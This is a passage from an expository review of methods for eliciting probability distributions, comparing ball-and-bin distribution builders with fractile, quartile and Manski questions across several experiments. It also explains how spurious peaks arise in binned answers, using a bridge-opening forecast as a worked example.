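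Participants then imagined putting the balls back, mixing them and drawing another 100. Some built the new draw on the screen by clicking 100 balls into ten bins, one for each number. Others stated fractiles, which were described without technical words. They pictured the new balls lined up from smallest to largest and gave the value of the 1st, 11th, 26th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 100th ball. The remaining participants stated only a mean, only an "average", or a lower and an upper limit. Those who gave limits had to be 90% sure of each, so the two limits formed an 80% range.

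The correct answers came from the numbers people had seen, because a new draw should look much like the old one. The researchers read the same fractiles off each ball user's histogram.

| Measure | 100 balls | Stated fractiles |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error of one answer | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Answers exactly right | 49% | 26% |
| Answers wrong by 3 or more | 11% | 33% |
| Rise in the answer when the correct value rises by 1 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
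| Average error of the group's mean answer | 0.78 | 1.47 |
| Shift in the group's mean answer between the two orders | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Share of the numbers inside the 80% range | 82% | 48% |

Someone who ignored the screen and answered as if all ten numbers were equally common would have had an average error of about 1.76 across the six sets. The fractile group did worse than this, while the ball users did much better.

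The rise of 0.52 means that when the correct value changed, fractile answers changed only about half as much. People answering fractile questions overestimated low values and underestimated high ones. Ball users showed little of this tendency.

People who stated a mean also did badly, even though the question gave them the formula. They were off by 1.58 on average, 70% more than the means calculated from balls. Answering 5.5 every time would have given an error of about 1.81.

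### How much of the gain comes from preventing confusion?

The seven fractile answers should never decrease as the questions move along the line of balls, but only about 40% of the fractile group followed this rule. Some people answered in reverse order, and others gave values that went up and down. Ball users couldn't make this mistake, because any histogram gives fractiles in the right order.

Someone who remembers everything perfectly but counts from the wrong end can appear to have a terrible memory. For the symmetric set, the correct answers are 2, 4, 4, 5, 7, 7 and 9. Reversing them gives 9, 7, 7, 5, 4, 4 and 2, for an average error of 3.7.

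Averaging over more people doesn't remove this kind of error. If a quarter of a large group reversed their answers and the rest answered perfectly, the group's mean answer for the 100th ball would be 7.25 instead of 9. Careless guessing has a similar effect, because guesses on a scale from 1 to 10 average out near the middle. Individual confusion can therefore bias the group's answer, and this could account for much of the pull towards the middle.

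Goldstein and Rothschild tested how much the confusion mattered by discarding everyone whose fractiles were out of order. Among the remaining 40%, the average individual error was about 1.18, still 26% larger than among the ball users, but the error of the group average fell to the same level as with balls.

Discarding the disordered answers removed about four-fifths of the gap between individuals (0.91 of 1.15) and the whole gap between group averages. This doesn't establish that preventing disorder accounts for four-fifths of the balls' advantage. People who keep seven answers in order have probably also paid more attention to the numbers, and the researchers didn't remove inattentive people from the ball group. They compared against random 40% samples of ball users, which matched the number of answers but not how carefully people gave them. Some of the people who passed the test may still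 have been confused, though, since anyone can type seven rising numbers.

A single number can't be out of order, so the larger individual error in the stated means must have another cause, such as difficulty in working out a mean from a fading memory of 100 numbers. Ball users left that calculation to the computer. At the group level, however, the difference between stated and calculated means was small enough to be due to chance.

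Goldstein and Rothschild suggest that balls may also improve recall. A person who has to place 100 of them may start with typical values, run out of those, and search memory for more extreme ones. The ranges people stated directly fit this idea. They were too narrow, and confusion about order can't be the only reason, because even when people kept the limits in order, their 80% ranges contained only 65% of the numbers. The researchers proposed separating recall from calculation by having people build a histogram first and then state fractiles while looking at it, so that any errors in the fractiles would come from calculation alone.

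### Did balls protect people from order effects?

The order in which the numbers appeared was irrelevant to the question, but the mean fractile answer differed by 1.2 units between the two orders, and the mean ball answer by 0.4. Goldstein and Rothschild conclude that irrelevant details of presentation affect stated answers more than ball answers.

But each combination of method, set and order had only about ten people, so the groups would differ somewhat by chance. The published trend lines imply that individual fractile answers scattered around the trend with a standard deviation of about 2.6 units, compared with about 1.5 for balls. Chance alone could therefore produce a typical gap of up to 0.9 units between two fractile groups and 0.5 between two ball groups. Most of the apparent order effect is probably due to this scatter.

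The cleaned data support the same conclusion. After the researchers removed the disordered fractile answers, the shift fell from 1.2 to 0.6, still above the 0.4 for balls. But this left only about four people in each fractile group, and averages of four people vary about 1.6 times as much as averages of ten. With groups of four, the ball users' shift of 0.4 would also have been about 0.6. This rough calculation suggests that people who understood the fractile questions were no more sensitive to order than people who placed balls.

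### What the task made easy

The participants had seen 100 balls and had to produce 100 balls, so someone who remembered "lots of 8s and a few 3s" could put many balls on 8 and a few on 3. To find the 26th ball in the line for the fractile question, the same person also had to do mental arithmetic, adding up the remembered counts from the left until they reached 26.

The bridge forecaster has no such counts to add up, and may find it as easy to think of an opening date that is equally likely to be too early or too late as to decide how many balls belong between 10 and 20 months. If the experiment had instead shown people summaries such as "half of the numbers are below 6", the fractile group would have started with the advantage.

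The range also suited the builder because it contained only ten possible values, each with its own bin. Nobody had to choose bin edges, and a ball's position showed its value exactly. The bridge forecaster's waits could fall anywhere from a few months to several years, so somebody would have to divide that range into bins, which can affect the answer.

Finally, the participants described how varied the balls in a bag were, whereas a forecaster asked when the bridge will open has to describe uncertainty about a single date. A person who has seen 23 fives among 100 numbers should expect about 23 in the next 100, give or take about 4, but the participants were not asked for that margin of error. They were also recalling numbers from a minute or two earlier, while people usually form beliefs from things they learned weeks or years ago. Goldstein and Rothschild point out that the two methods might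 lose accuracy at different rates over such periods.

### Two pills and 72 students

A British health-research experiment came closer to measuring doubt about a fact. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making*, recruited 72 students with a background in health, most of them undergraduates. After training, the students worked in supervised sessions of about two hours. Their pay depended partly on their accuracy and averaged about £31.

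Each student played a doctor who chose one of two pills for between 6 and 13 patients a day and then saw how many recovered. Afterwards, the student estimated what share of the whole population would become symptom-free with the better pill. The share was a fixed but unknown number, so the right answer was a distribution that narrowed as evidence accumulated. Bojke and colleagues could calculate this distribution from the patients each student had seen.

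In one condition, the students saw 25 days of results with a constant underlying success rate, which gave them good evidence. In the other, they saw only 10 days of results, and the success rate varied from day to day. Every student answered by both methods in both conditions, for a total of 288 distributions.

With both methods, students first gave limits that the share was very unlikely to fall outside. For bisection, they then gave a median and two quartiles. For the ball-and-bin method, which used chips, the software divided each student's range into bins and supplied twice as many chips as bins. According to the protocol, *Design of the experiments*, students using either method saw a summary of what their answer implied and could revise it. A student who used bisection, for example, saw that their answer made the share as likely to lie between the quartiles as outside them.

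In this experiment, chips did not reduce the error in the centre of the distribution. The average error was close to zero with both methods, and the typical size of the errors, ignoring direction, was similar. But individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in the error of the mean.

Both methods produced distributions of the wrong width. With good evidence, the students' distributions were typically almost four times as wide as they should have been. After 25 days they had seen roughly 240 patients, enough to bring the correct standard deviation down to about 3 percentage points, but a typical answer had a standard deviation of about 12. With weak evidence, the typical distribution was only about half as wide as it should have been. The students barely adjusted their confidence to the amount of evidence, even when they used chips. Chips did somewhat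 better than bisection when the evidence was good, because bisection tended to produce even wider distributions, but the two methods gave similar widths when the evidence was weak.

Bojke and colleagues' analysis would have made the methods look more alike, because they fitted a beta distribution to each answer using the student's opening limits as well as the chips or quartiles. The students gave those limits in the same way under both methods, so part of the information behind each fitted curve did not depend on the method being tested. With 72 students and so much individual variation, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference.

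Even so, a difference as large as the one between 0.94 and 2.09 should have been visible. The most likely reason it wasn't is that these students had training, a sequence of simple questions and a chance to correct themselves, while the online workers had none of these. The students still preferred chips. More of them called chips easy than bisection (43% against 24%), and 65% would have chosen chips for another exercise.

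Chips users were also more willing to revise their answers. In a later part of the study, the students saw an invented summary of other people's answers. 20 of 35 chips users then revised their distribution, compared with 12 of 37 bisection users. This may be because moving a few chips is easier than reconsidering three quartiles. If so, some people who don't revise their fractiles may be avoiding work rather than expressing a firm belief. The students who revised had been about as accurate as those who didn't, so revising was not a sign of a poor first answer.

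### Better individuals, worse averages

In the election experiment by Leemann and colleagues, untrained online workers answered questions about imaginary local results drawn from one of four beta distributions. Some placed 100 balls in twelve bins that ran from 25% to 85% of the vote. Others answered a fractile question by giving a median and two quartiles. They then saw the four resulting intervals and could change their answers if the intervals didn't seem equally likely.

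Leemann and colleagues scored the answers by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the information lost when one distribution stands in for another. If p is the true density and q the stated one, it is

KL = ∫ p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x)) dx

The divergence is 0 when the stated and true distributions match, and it has no upper limit. For a bell curve with the right centre, it is about 0.32 if the stated curve is twice as wide as the true one and 0.81 if it is half as wide. An answer that is too narrow therefore has a higher divergence than one that is too wide by the same factor.

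The researchers calculated the divergence for each person and for a single curve fitted to each group. The table shows the median for individuals and the result for each group's curve.

| True vote shares | Balls, individuals | Quartiles, individuals | Balls, group | Quartiles, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50%, narrow | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Centred on 50%, wide | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
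| Centred on 67%, narrow | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Centred on 67%, wide | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

Individual answers were better with balls in three of the four conditions, but group answers were better with quartiles in three of the four. The individual scores exclude people whose answers made no sense, such as a lower quartile above the median, so balls had an advantage even over fractile respondents who gave consistent answers.

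We would expect the reversal at the group level if ball answers have less noise but more bias. Averaging couldn't remove the ball users' shared bias towards an even split, which centred their answers on about 60 to 62% when the true results averaged 67%.

The bins can explain only part of this bias. The middle of the grid was at 55%, so a tendency to fill the bins equally should have raised the answers when the true centre was 50%, but they stayed at 50%. Participants may have favoured an even split of the vote because they expected elections to be close.

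The group scores also depend on how the analysis combined people's answers, which put balls at a disadvantage. Suppose two people each state a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, one centred on 60% and the other on 70%. Fitting one curve to their quartiles in effect averages the values they named, which gives a curve centred on 65% with a standard deviation of 5. Fitting one curve to their balls in effect pools all the balls into a single histogram, which has a standard deviation of about 7 because the two people disagree about the centre.

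Ball users as a group looked too uncertain in all four conditions, and at least some of that extra width probably came from this pooling. Pooling may also have widened the ball answers in the survey about Donald Trump's vote share, since Democrats and Republicans expected different results. But it can't explain why the centre was wrong.

The check at the end of the quartile questions, a single extra question, improved the fractile answers more than switching to balls would have. Leemann and colleagues also tried the quartile questions without it. For one of the distributions centred on 67%, the group's divergence was 0.13 with the check and 0.98 without it. The fitted standard deviation was 5.4 percentage points with the check and 3.0 without it; the correct figure was 4.9.

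The Manski question, another format that needed no graphics, did better than either. In this format, named after the economist Charles Manski, people give the most likely value and their own lower and upper bounds, then state the chance of a result beyond each bound. The bridge forecaster might answer 16 months, with bounds of 10 and 40 months and an 8% chance of a result beyond each. The Manski question had the lowest divergence for groups, at 0.28 summed over the four conditions, compared with 0.65 for quartiles and 0.91 for balls. Its median divergence for individuals was also the lowest, at 0.25, compared with 0.30 for balls and 0.48 for quartiles.

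However, the analysis treated the most likely value as the mean. This made little difference for the election results, where the two were almost equal, but it would underestimate the mean of the bridge forecaster's subjective distribution by about seven months.

### Do 100 balls take longer?

In the election experiment, the whole survey took a median of 199 seconds when respondents placed 100 balls and 200 seconds when they typed quartiles. The Manski version took 170 seconds, though differences of this size could be due to chance.

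Rothschild, Goldstein and Teschner, in *A Competition Among New Methods For Eliciting Probability Distributions*, compared the traditional questions with seven graphical interfaces. The most complicated interfaces took less time than the traditional questions and gave more accurate answers for both individuals and groups. They also took less effort once people had learned to use them. This result supports the earlier ping-pong experiment but is not fully independent of it, because two of the three researchers had also run that experiment.

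The larger problem with unchecked fractile questions is unusable answers. If a researcher discards disordered answers and only 40% remain, the study needs 250 participants to get 100 usable responses.

### Tidy answers can still be wrong

*A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization* (Kim, Walls and colleagues, 2019) measured consistency in a way that allowed people to hold different beliefs. In its second study, 800 online workers first stated a distribution for an unknown proportion, such as the share of women in the technology industry who feel that mental health often affects their work. They then saw survey data and stated a new distribution. Given someone's first answer and the data, the laws of probability determine what the second answer should be, so the researchers could compare each person's second answer with the correct update of their first.

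Participants used one of four methods, none of which involved fractiles. Some placed 100 balls in bins five percentage points wide, and others gave a best guess and the chance that the truth lay close to it. The rest named five plausible values one at a time, by typing or by clicking on icons, and said how confident they were in each. The choice of method had no consistent effect on how close people came to the correct update, though errors were slightly less scattered among those who used balls.

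That small gain in consistency may have little to do with what people believe. Of the 200 people who used balls, 110 built a nearly symmetric pile across more than three bins. Kim and colleagues suspect that many of them followed a rule of thumb about what a distribution should look like. If two people with different beliefs both build a symmetric pile out of habit, their answers will be less scattered but will leave out some of what they believe.

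The neat piles were far too wide when the data came from a study of 750,000 people in assisted living. That much evidence should leave a person almost certain of the proportion, with a standard deviation below 0.06 percentage points, but a pile more than three bins wide covers over 15 points. Each bin covered five points, so even someone who understood this perfectly could have done no better than put all the balls in one bin.

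People using the other methods, which had no such bins, were also far too uncertain. Across all four methods, the median person updated as if the large study had contained about 52 people and a survey of 158 people had contained about 41. When the researchers swapped the sample sizes between the two topics, people were again too uncertain after the large sample. Like the pill experiment, this suggests that people adjust too little to the amount of evidence, however they report their beliefs.

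In *Misestimating Probability Distributions of Repeated Events*, Urminsky (2014) found another error that persisted when the method changed. Online participants judged how likely each number of successes was in ten events that each had a 50% chance of success, such as the number of heads in ten coin flips. They had no sample to remember and had to work out the distribution. Some adjusted a histogram, some typed eleven numbers that had to add up to 100, and others picked the most accurate of six ready-made graphs.

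The participants who made their own distributions centred them correctly on five heads, but gave too much probability to extreme results and to exactly five, and too little to results in between, such as three or seven. The average variance was 4.93, compared with the correct value of 2.5. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the histogram and the typed numbers. People who picked a graph had smaller errors, unsurprisingly, because they could choose only from six reasonable shapes. But only 26% chose the right one, and the average of the chosen graphs also had too much probability in the tails.

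Urminsky then removed the strange answers, much as Goldstein and Rothschild had done, keeping only distributions that fell steadily on both sides of five and dropping those that were nearly flat or put everything on one result. This left 55% of the sample and lowered the average variance to 3.55, which was still 42% too high. Confusion and carelessness had made the answers worse, but people who gave sensible shapes still shared a mistake.

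Random error could produce part of that mistake. An estimate of a tiny probability can't go below zero, so errors tend to push it up. But Urminsky points out that this can't explain why people also overestimated the probability of the most likely result.

The same participants did better with the heights of American men, whose true distribution across eleven bins had almost the same shape as the coin-flip distribution. The average error score was 19.8 for heights and 29.6 for the chance events. People have seen many men and can report what they remember, but few have watched hundreds of series of ten coin flips. Knowledge of statistics also helped, as business students who had taken statistics had an error score of 16.0 on a version about survey sampling. That was less than half the score of the general online sample, even though the students wrote their numbers on paper instead of using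 a graphical interface.

### Which errors fall, and for whom

Ball-and-bin questions most clearly help untrained people who answer a short survey alone and have to report something they have seen many times. They often misunderstand fractile questions, and a distribution builder prevents the worst errors by making it impossible to give fractiles in the wrong order. It also spares them the arithmetic of turning remembered counts into a median or a mean. These gains are large enough to matter whenever a researcher uses each person's answer separately, for instance to test whether people who are less sure about inflation save more.

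The case for balls is weaker for group averages. In the ping-pong experiment, balls had no advantage over the fractile answers that were in order, and in the election experiment they usually did worse than checked quartiles. Researchers who must use fractiles can get much of the benefit of balls by having the software reject answers that are out of order and asking people whether the intervals seem equally likely. Both steps are less of a burden than discarding 60% of the responses.

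Trained people seem to gain little accuracy from using balls and bins instead of fractile questions. However, the evidence comes from one small experiment with students, and none of these studies tested the two methods on experts in their own field. The bridge forecaster, who has a facilitator, could reasonably choose whichever method feels easier. Neither method would prevent overconfidence after seeing three late bridges or underconfidence after seeing three hundred.

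Less noise also doesn't guarantee a more informative answer. Fractiles were more reliable than five coarse bins in the surveys by Zhu and colleagues. A builder with few bins could also hide real differences between people, whose answers might agree closely only because the grid limits how much they can differ.

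## Why do one-peaked beliefs come out with several peaks?

A distribution builder with too many bins for its balls can show detail that isn't part of the belief, while one with too few bins hides detail. The bridge forecaster's belief has one peak, but the closest match that 20 balls allow can have two peaks, or even six.

### Twenty balls and a gap

To place 20 balls faithfully, the forecaster can divide the belief into 20 equally likely slices and put a ball at the median of each, at the 2.5%, 7.5%, 12.5% fractiles and so on up to 97.5%. The first ball goes at 7.5 months, the tenth at 19.4, and the last three at 35.6, 41.1 and 53.3. The table shows these 20 balls on three grids.

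| Bin width | Balls in each bin, starting from zero | Peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 2, 8, 6, 2, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 5 months | 0, 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 months | 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 6 |

On the five-month grid, the bin from 45 to 50 months is empty and the next one holds a single ball, even though the forecaster gives the empty bin a higher probability (1.9%) than the bin with the ball (1.2%). A researcher could easily mistake that ball for a second peak and conclude that the forecaster fears a particular event that would delay the bridge past month 50.

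The gap appears because the slices in the tail are wider than the five-month bins. The tenth slice runs from 18.8 to 20 months, but the nineteenth runs from 38.0 to 45.5, and the twentieth covers everything after that. With N balls placed this way, a bin that holds at least 1/N of the probability always gets a ball, and a bin that holds less may stay empty. Here N is 20, and every bin beyond month 35 may stay empty because it holds less than 5%.

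A forecaster who dislikes the gap can move the last ball down one bin, so that the tail becomes an unbroken row of single balls. The answer then gives no chance to a wait of more than 50 months, although the forecaster believes the chance is 3.3%. Filling the gap with a ball from the bin between 25 and 30 months instead overstates the chance of a wait of more than 45 months, which becomes 10% when it should be 5.2%.

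Rounding each bin's probability to whole balls gives 0, 2, 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, which looks most like the forecaster's density. But it puts no balls beyond month 45, so its cumulative total is wrong by 5.2 percentage points at month 45. The histogram with the gap and the false peak is more accurate by this measure, because it is never wrong by more than 2.3 points at any bin edge.

Hullman describes the resulting ambiguity in *Subtleties of discretized density plots*, a blog post about a project in which people, including network analysts, placed 20 balls to show what they had learned from an animated diagram. Ideally they would place the balls as the bridge forecaster did above. But Hullman suspected that some would find it unnatural to leave gaps, because people don't leave holes in a continuous curve when they draw one. Someone who had understood the diagram perfectly could then appear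 to have misread it. The researcher couldn't tell whether the person believed the tail was short and smooth or had closed the gaps in a longer one.

Hullman considers replacing the preset bins with a bare number line and letting the software work out suitable bins as the person places the balls. A simpler solution is to tell people whether gaps are allowed. Everyone's answers would then at least mean the same thing, though the builder would be less self-explanatory.

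Rounding can also create extra peaks in the middle of the range. Twenty balls can't be shared equally among eight bins, so a person who thinks all eight are equally likely has to put three balls in some and two in others. If they alternate, a flat belief comes out with four peaks.

### Chance, round numbers and haste

People may imagine one possible outcome after another and place a ball for each. They probably don't calculate fractiles first. *Estimating Individual Responses when Tomorrow Matters* (2023) uses a similar model for survey answers in which people divide 100 points among 12 bins to describe their future income. It treats each answer as 100 random draws from a bell curve.

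If N balls are random draws, the number that land in a bin with probability p varies with a standard deviation of

√(N × p × (1 − p))

The bridge forecaster's most likely five-month bin, from 15 to 20 months, has a probability of 21.7%. With 20 balls, it should get 4.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The next bin should get 3.4 on average, but random variation would give it more balls than the most likely bin in about 31% of answers. With 100 balls, this would still happen in about 21% of answers. Adding balls reduces errors from random placement more slowly than it reduces rounding errors.

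Histograms of data have a similar problem. According to *Visualize Continuous Variables*, too many bins bring out random ups and downs that would not reappear in a new set of comparable data. Peaks from random placement should also move if the forecaster does the task again, but a forecaster who follows the same rule will leave the gap at 45 months every time.

Round numbers can also create peaks that come back. Suppose the forecaster thinks in half-years and moves each of the 20 balls to the nearest multiple of six months. On the five-month grid, the answer becomes 0, 1, 5, 5, 4, 0, 2, 1, 1, 0, 1. The forecaster gives the bin from 25 to 30 months a 12% chance, but it is empty because it contains no multiple of six (30 counts towards the next bin). The histogram has three peaks, two of which come after gaps. Bins centred on 6, 12, 18 months and so on would remove the gap at 25 months, but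 not the one in the tail.

Other peaks come from people who want to finish quickly or don't understand the task. Those who put everything in one bin, as some did for the New York temperature, each produce a single spike, and their pooled answers have many peaks. Comerford, in *Response Bias in Survey Measures of Expectations*, used measures of numeracy and tests of coherence to check the answers of 117,000 people in the New York Fed's household survey. When people forecast inflation by dividing up percentages, their answers had a reporting bias too large to ignore, and those who skipped the question were not a random selection. A simple verbal question about inflation had neither problem.

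The bins themselves must cause some of the two-peaked answers in such surveys, because Becker, Duersch and colleagues got fewer of them by centring the scale on each person's forecast.

### Two peaks from a flat distribution

People may also form beliefs with more peaks than the evidence supports, whereas all the explanations above assume that the belief has one peak and the answer distorts it. Nie, Wang and Zhang (2021), in *Illusory bimodality in repeated reconstructions of probability distributions*, tested for extra peaks in the beliefs of 48 students at Peking University. The students watched animated meteors fall on a planet, 60 at a time, and then set the heights of 20 bars to show how likely a meteor was to land at each of 20 places. They did this 30 times for each planet, knowing that they would earn the most by matching the true distribution.

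On some planets the true distribution had two peaks, and on others it was flat. Averaging the students' answers could hide peaks that fell in different places, so Nie and colleagues measured the waves in each answer separately. If p(j) is the probability a student gave to place j, the strength of a wave that rises and falls k times across the screen is

P(k) = (Σ p(j) × cos(2πjk/20))² + (Σ p(j) × sin(2πjk/20))²

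A perfectly flat answer scores 0 for every k from 1 to 19. An answer with one broad hump scores highest at k = 1, and an answer with two similar humps scores highest at k = 2.

In students' answers for the flat planets, the two-hump wave was stronger than in answers whose 20 bars the researchers had shuffled at random. It was still stronger after students had seen up to 1,800 meteors from the same flat distribution. The wave also appeared among the 16 students who began with a flat planet and had not yet seen a two-peaked one.

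Comparing the answers with shuffled versions is a lenient test, because shuffling also destroys any smoothness. A student who drags the mouse across the bars will give neighbouring bars similar heights, and this alone strengthens all the slow waves. But smoothness should strengthen the one-hump wave at least as much as the two-hump wave, and in the first experiment the two-hump wave was stronger. That experiment also shifted the true distribution a fifth of the way towards each answer, which could have amplified a chance pattern in the early answers. In the second experiment the distribution stayed fixed, and only the two-hump wave was clearly above the shuffled level. So the students' answers tended towards two humps, though the wave measure doesn't show how prominent those humps were.

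The newest experiments support the same conclusion. *Human learning of probability distributions is biased toward moderate structural complexity* (Teng, Wenliang and Zhang, 2026) describes experiments in which participants were told that invisible volcanoes were throwing out stones. After seeing 10 or 70 stones, people reported how many volcanoes there were, where each one was, how widely it scattered its stones and how often it erupted. When all the stones came from a single bell curve, the 21 people in the first experiment reported about three volcanoes on average. The spreads of stones they reported for these volcanoes barely overlapped, so the combined curve was bumpy.

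People reported more clusters as they saw more evidence. *Bounded rationality in structured density estimation*, an earlier paper by the same researchers on the first three experiments, reports an average of 2.6 clusters after 10 stones and 3.2 after 70. In a version with written numbers instead of stones, the average rose from 2.8 to 4.3, even though every true distribution had a single peak. The overall curve got closer to the truth as people saw more stones, so they were learning roughly where the probability lay while splitting it into too many groups.

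Teng and colleagues explain this with a model in which people sort each new observation into an existing cluster or start a new one. Before taking into account where observation t + 1 falls, the chance of starting a new cluster is

α / (t + α), with α = α₀ × e^(−rK)

where K is the number of clusters so far. A positive r makes people more reluctant to add clusters as the number grows, perhaps because they have to remember them all. The model never merges clusters, so an early accident, such as two stones landing far from the rest, can leave a lasting bump.

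A question about volcanoes may invite people to find several, so Teng and colleagues ran five more experiments in which people only had to choose the picture that best matched the stones. In the last, which was preregistered, 216 people chose between the true bell curve and a curve with several clusters that explained the stones about equally well. They preferred the clusters, even on the first trial, which makes it unlikely that the reporting method alone was responsible. In an earlier study of movement, *Human representation of visuo-motor uncertainty as mixtures of orthogonal basis distributions*, Zhang, Daw and Maloney (2015) inferred people's beliefs about their own aiming errors from a series of choices. Their results also suggested that people represent one-peaked distributions with several peaks.

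But people can also miss peaks that are there. In *How effective is incidental learning of the shape of probability distributions?*, Tran, Vul and Pashler (2017) had 30 students click on 180 discs that appeared mostly in two parts of a line. When the students tried to produce 180 similar positions, their clicks showed no sign of two peaks. A second group, warned about the test, did no better. A third group saw discs only in the two parts, with an empty stretch between them, and did reproduce the two peaks. The students were busy hitting targets and never saw their answers as a histogram, which may be why they behaved so differently from those who watched meteors. The third group's result also suggests that an empty stretch is a strong sign of two groups, so a researcher who sees the gap in the bridge histogram may find it hard to ignore.

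All of this concerns distributions that people learned by watching examples, so it may not apply to the bridge forecaster. But if someone's belief really has an extra peak, smoothing it away makes the answer describe the belief less accurately, even though it describes the world more accurately.

### Stickers from deans

The laboratory studies used students and clean interfaces. In *Dealing with Imperfect Elicitation Results*, Schoot, Griffioen and Winter (2021) describe how 36 senior Dutch academics, including deans and heads of department, used a paper version of the roulette method. Each expert predicted what percentage of PhD candidates would try to publish results in three situations: when a colleague had probably made up the data, when a colleague had removed inconvenient outliers, and when the team wanted to split one study into three similar articles. The experts made each prediction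 by placing 20 stickers, each worth 5% probability, along a line from 0 to 100%.

The interviews produced 108 distributions. Schoot and colleagues discarded six, three of them from an expert who had misunderstood the line. Of the remaining 102, only 23 could go into the SHELF software without changes. In the others, the stickers overlapped, ran off the end of the line or formed a cloud instead of columns. The reasons were often practical. Experts were short of time, and some had hands too large for the stickers.

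Two of the repairs deal with gaps. When an expert left part of a sketched distribution without stickers, the researchers added stickers halfway between the neighbouring columns. When a lone sticker lay far from the rest, they made it wider and flatter, so that it still counted for 5%.

The second repair is much better for the bridge forecaster's 20 balls. It spreads the last ball evenly from 45 to 60 months, which keeps the chance of waiting more than 45 months at 5%, close to the forecaster's 5.2%. It also gives a 3.3% chance of waiting more than 50 months, which is exactly right. The first repair adds a 21st ball in the empty bin, which raises the chance of waiting more than 45 months to 2/21, or 9.5%. But the first repair makes sense if the expert has drawn an outline and run out of stickers.

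The study also shows that a spike isn't always a sign of haste. Eight of the academics put all their stickers on zero for the made-up data. The interviewer explained to experts who answered this way what their answer meant, and they kept it, so they seem to have meant it. But they were wrong. *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia* (2021) reports the survey they were trying to predict, in which 5.9% of PhD candidates said they would publish in that case.

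One of the six discarded distributions had two peaks. Schoot and colleagues left it out because the beta distributions they were fitting could not match its shape. The expert may have placed the stickers badly, or may have thought that PhD candidates would behave in one of two quite different ways.

### When the second peak is meant

Suppose the city council is about to vote on extra money for the bridge, and a second forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of approval. The forecaster expects the bridge to open in about 15 months if the council approves the money, with a standard deviation of 2 months, and in about 40 months if it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 4. With each ball placed at the middle of its slice, the forecaster's 20 balls fill the five-month bins like this: 0, 0, 7, 7, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1.

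These balls have the same mean as the first forecaster's, 22.5 months, and the standard deviations are almost the same (11.9 and 11.5 months). A researcher who summarised each answer by these two numbers would think the forecasters agreed.

Fitting a lognormal curve to the second forecaster's mean and standard deviation gives a median of 19.9 months and a log standard deviation of 0.50, which almost exactly matches the first forecaster's belief. Under the fitted curve, the chance of an opening between months 20 and 30 is 29%, but the second forecaster thinks it is below 1%. The fit also lowers the chance of waiting more than 35 months from 27% to 13%. A contractor who used the curve to decide how long to rent equipment would plan for an intermediate delay that the forecaster considers very unlikely.

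Quartiles would also hide the gap, as they did for the steel-shipment belief. Two fixed-value questions would reveal it, because the forecaster would give a 70% chance of an opening within 20 months and the same chance within 30 months. But a researcher would have to suspect the gap before choosing those values.

### Telling a real peak from a false one

The most direct way to test whether a peak is real is to ask the forecaster about it. A facilitator who sees the lone ball in the first histogram can ask whether the bridge is really less likely to open between months 45 and 50 than between months 50 and 55. The first forecaster will say no. If asked why months 20 to 30 are empty, the second forecaster will cite the council vote. The question should be neutral, because someone who has to justify a peak may invent a reason for it.

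It should also come before any curve fitting. In *Proposal for a Five-Step Method to Elicit Expert Judgment*, experts see how the software has represented their belief and can accept or adjust it. But the method describes a belief by its location, scale and shape. A standard curve with those three parameters usually has only one peak, so an expert with a two-peaked belief might never get a good match.

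An online survey has no interviewer to ask people about their answers, but the researcher can have them answer twice. In *Plinko*, DiBerardino, Filipowicz and colleagues (2021) asked 266 students to draw where balls would land after falling through a triangle of pegs. Before seeing any balls fall, 86 of the students drew two peaks, although a real board of this kind produces one. In a separate experiment, the researchers pretended that the computer had failed and had 30 students redraw their expectations about two minutes later. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two drawings by the same student had an average similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.33 for drawings paired at random.

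Unlike jagged drawings, smooth ones mostly kept their shape. Part of this difference comes from the similarity measure, which gives a very low score when narrow spikes move by one slot. Still, peaks that disappear within minutes are unlikely to reflect a firm belief. Peaks that stay could reflect a real belief, a habit of using round numbers or a rule for placing balls.

Widening the bins can distinguish some false peaks from real ones. With ten-month bins, the first forecaster's false peak disappears, while the second forecaster's balls become 0, 14, 0, 3, 3, with the gap still there. Shifting the five-month bins by half a bin would not remove the false peak, because the first forecaster's last ball would still be on its own. The new bins also have to be narrower than the real gap. Fifteen-month bins would turn the second forecaster's answer into 7, 7, 5, 1 and hide the effect of the vote.

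A researcher can try wider bins by regrouping the balls already placed, but only a new answer shows whether the person would fill the new bins in the same way. That answer may also differ because the question format changed. In *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024) questioned the same American households using both bins and scenarios. Inflation forecasts differed between the two designs, and unemployment forecasts differed somewhat. A small change in shape between two formats is therefore weak evidence that the first answer was careless. A large second group of balls that appears in both formats is much stronger evidence of a real belief.

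Finally, the researcher can fit a one-peaked curve and calculate how often random draws from it would leave the same gap. If the first forecaster's balls were random draws from the lognormal belief, the bin from 45 to 50 months would be empty about two-thirds of the time, so the gap is not evidence of a second peak. If the second forecaster's balls were random draws from the lognormal curve fitted to them, the ten months from 20 to 30 would be empty in only about one in 1,000 answers.

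That result depends on which curve is assumed. Moving two of the second forecaster's balls gives 0, 0, 7, 7, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, which has one peak and a long flat tail. If this were the true belief, random placement would leave months 20 to 30 empty about 12% of the time. Twenty balls can rule out a particular one-peaked curve, but they can't easily rule out all of them. Asking the forecaster about the council vote would therefore settle the matter faster than a better statistical test.

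## Does live feedback, such as a kernel density overlay, improve the answer?

In an online survey, no interviewer can ask the bridge forecaster about the gap at 45 months, but the software can give feedback while the forecaster places and moves the balls. It can show a running count, a statement of what the answer implies, a fitted curve or a kernel density overlay, and each reveals different mistakes.

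### From a count to a curve

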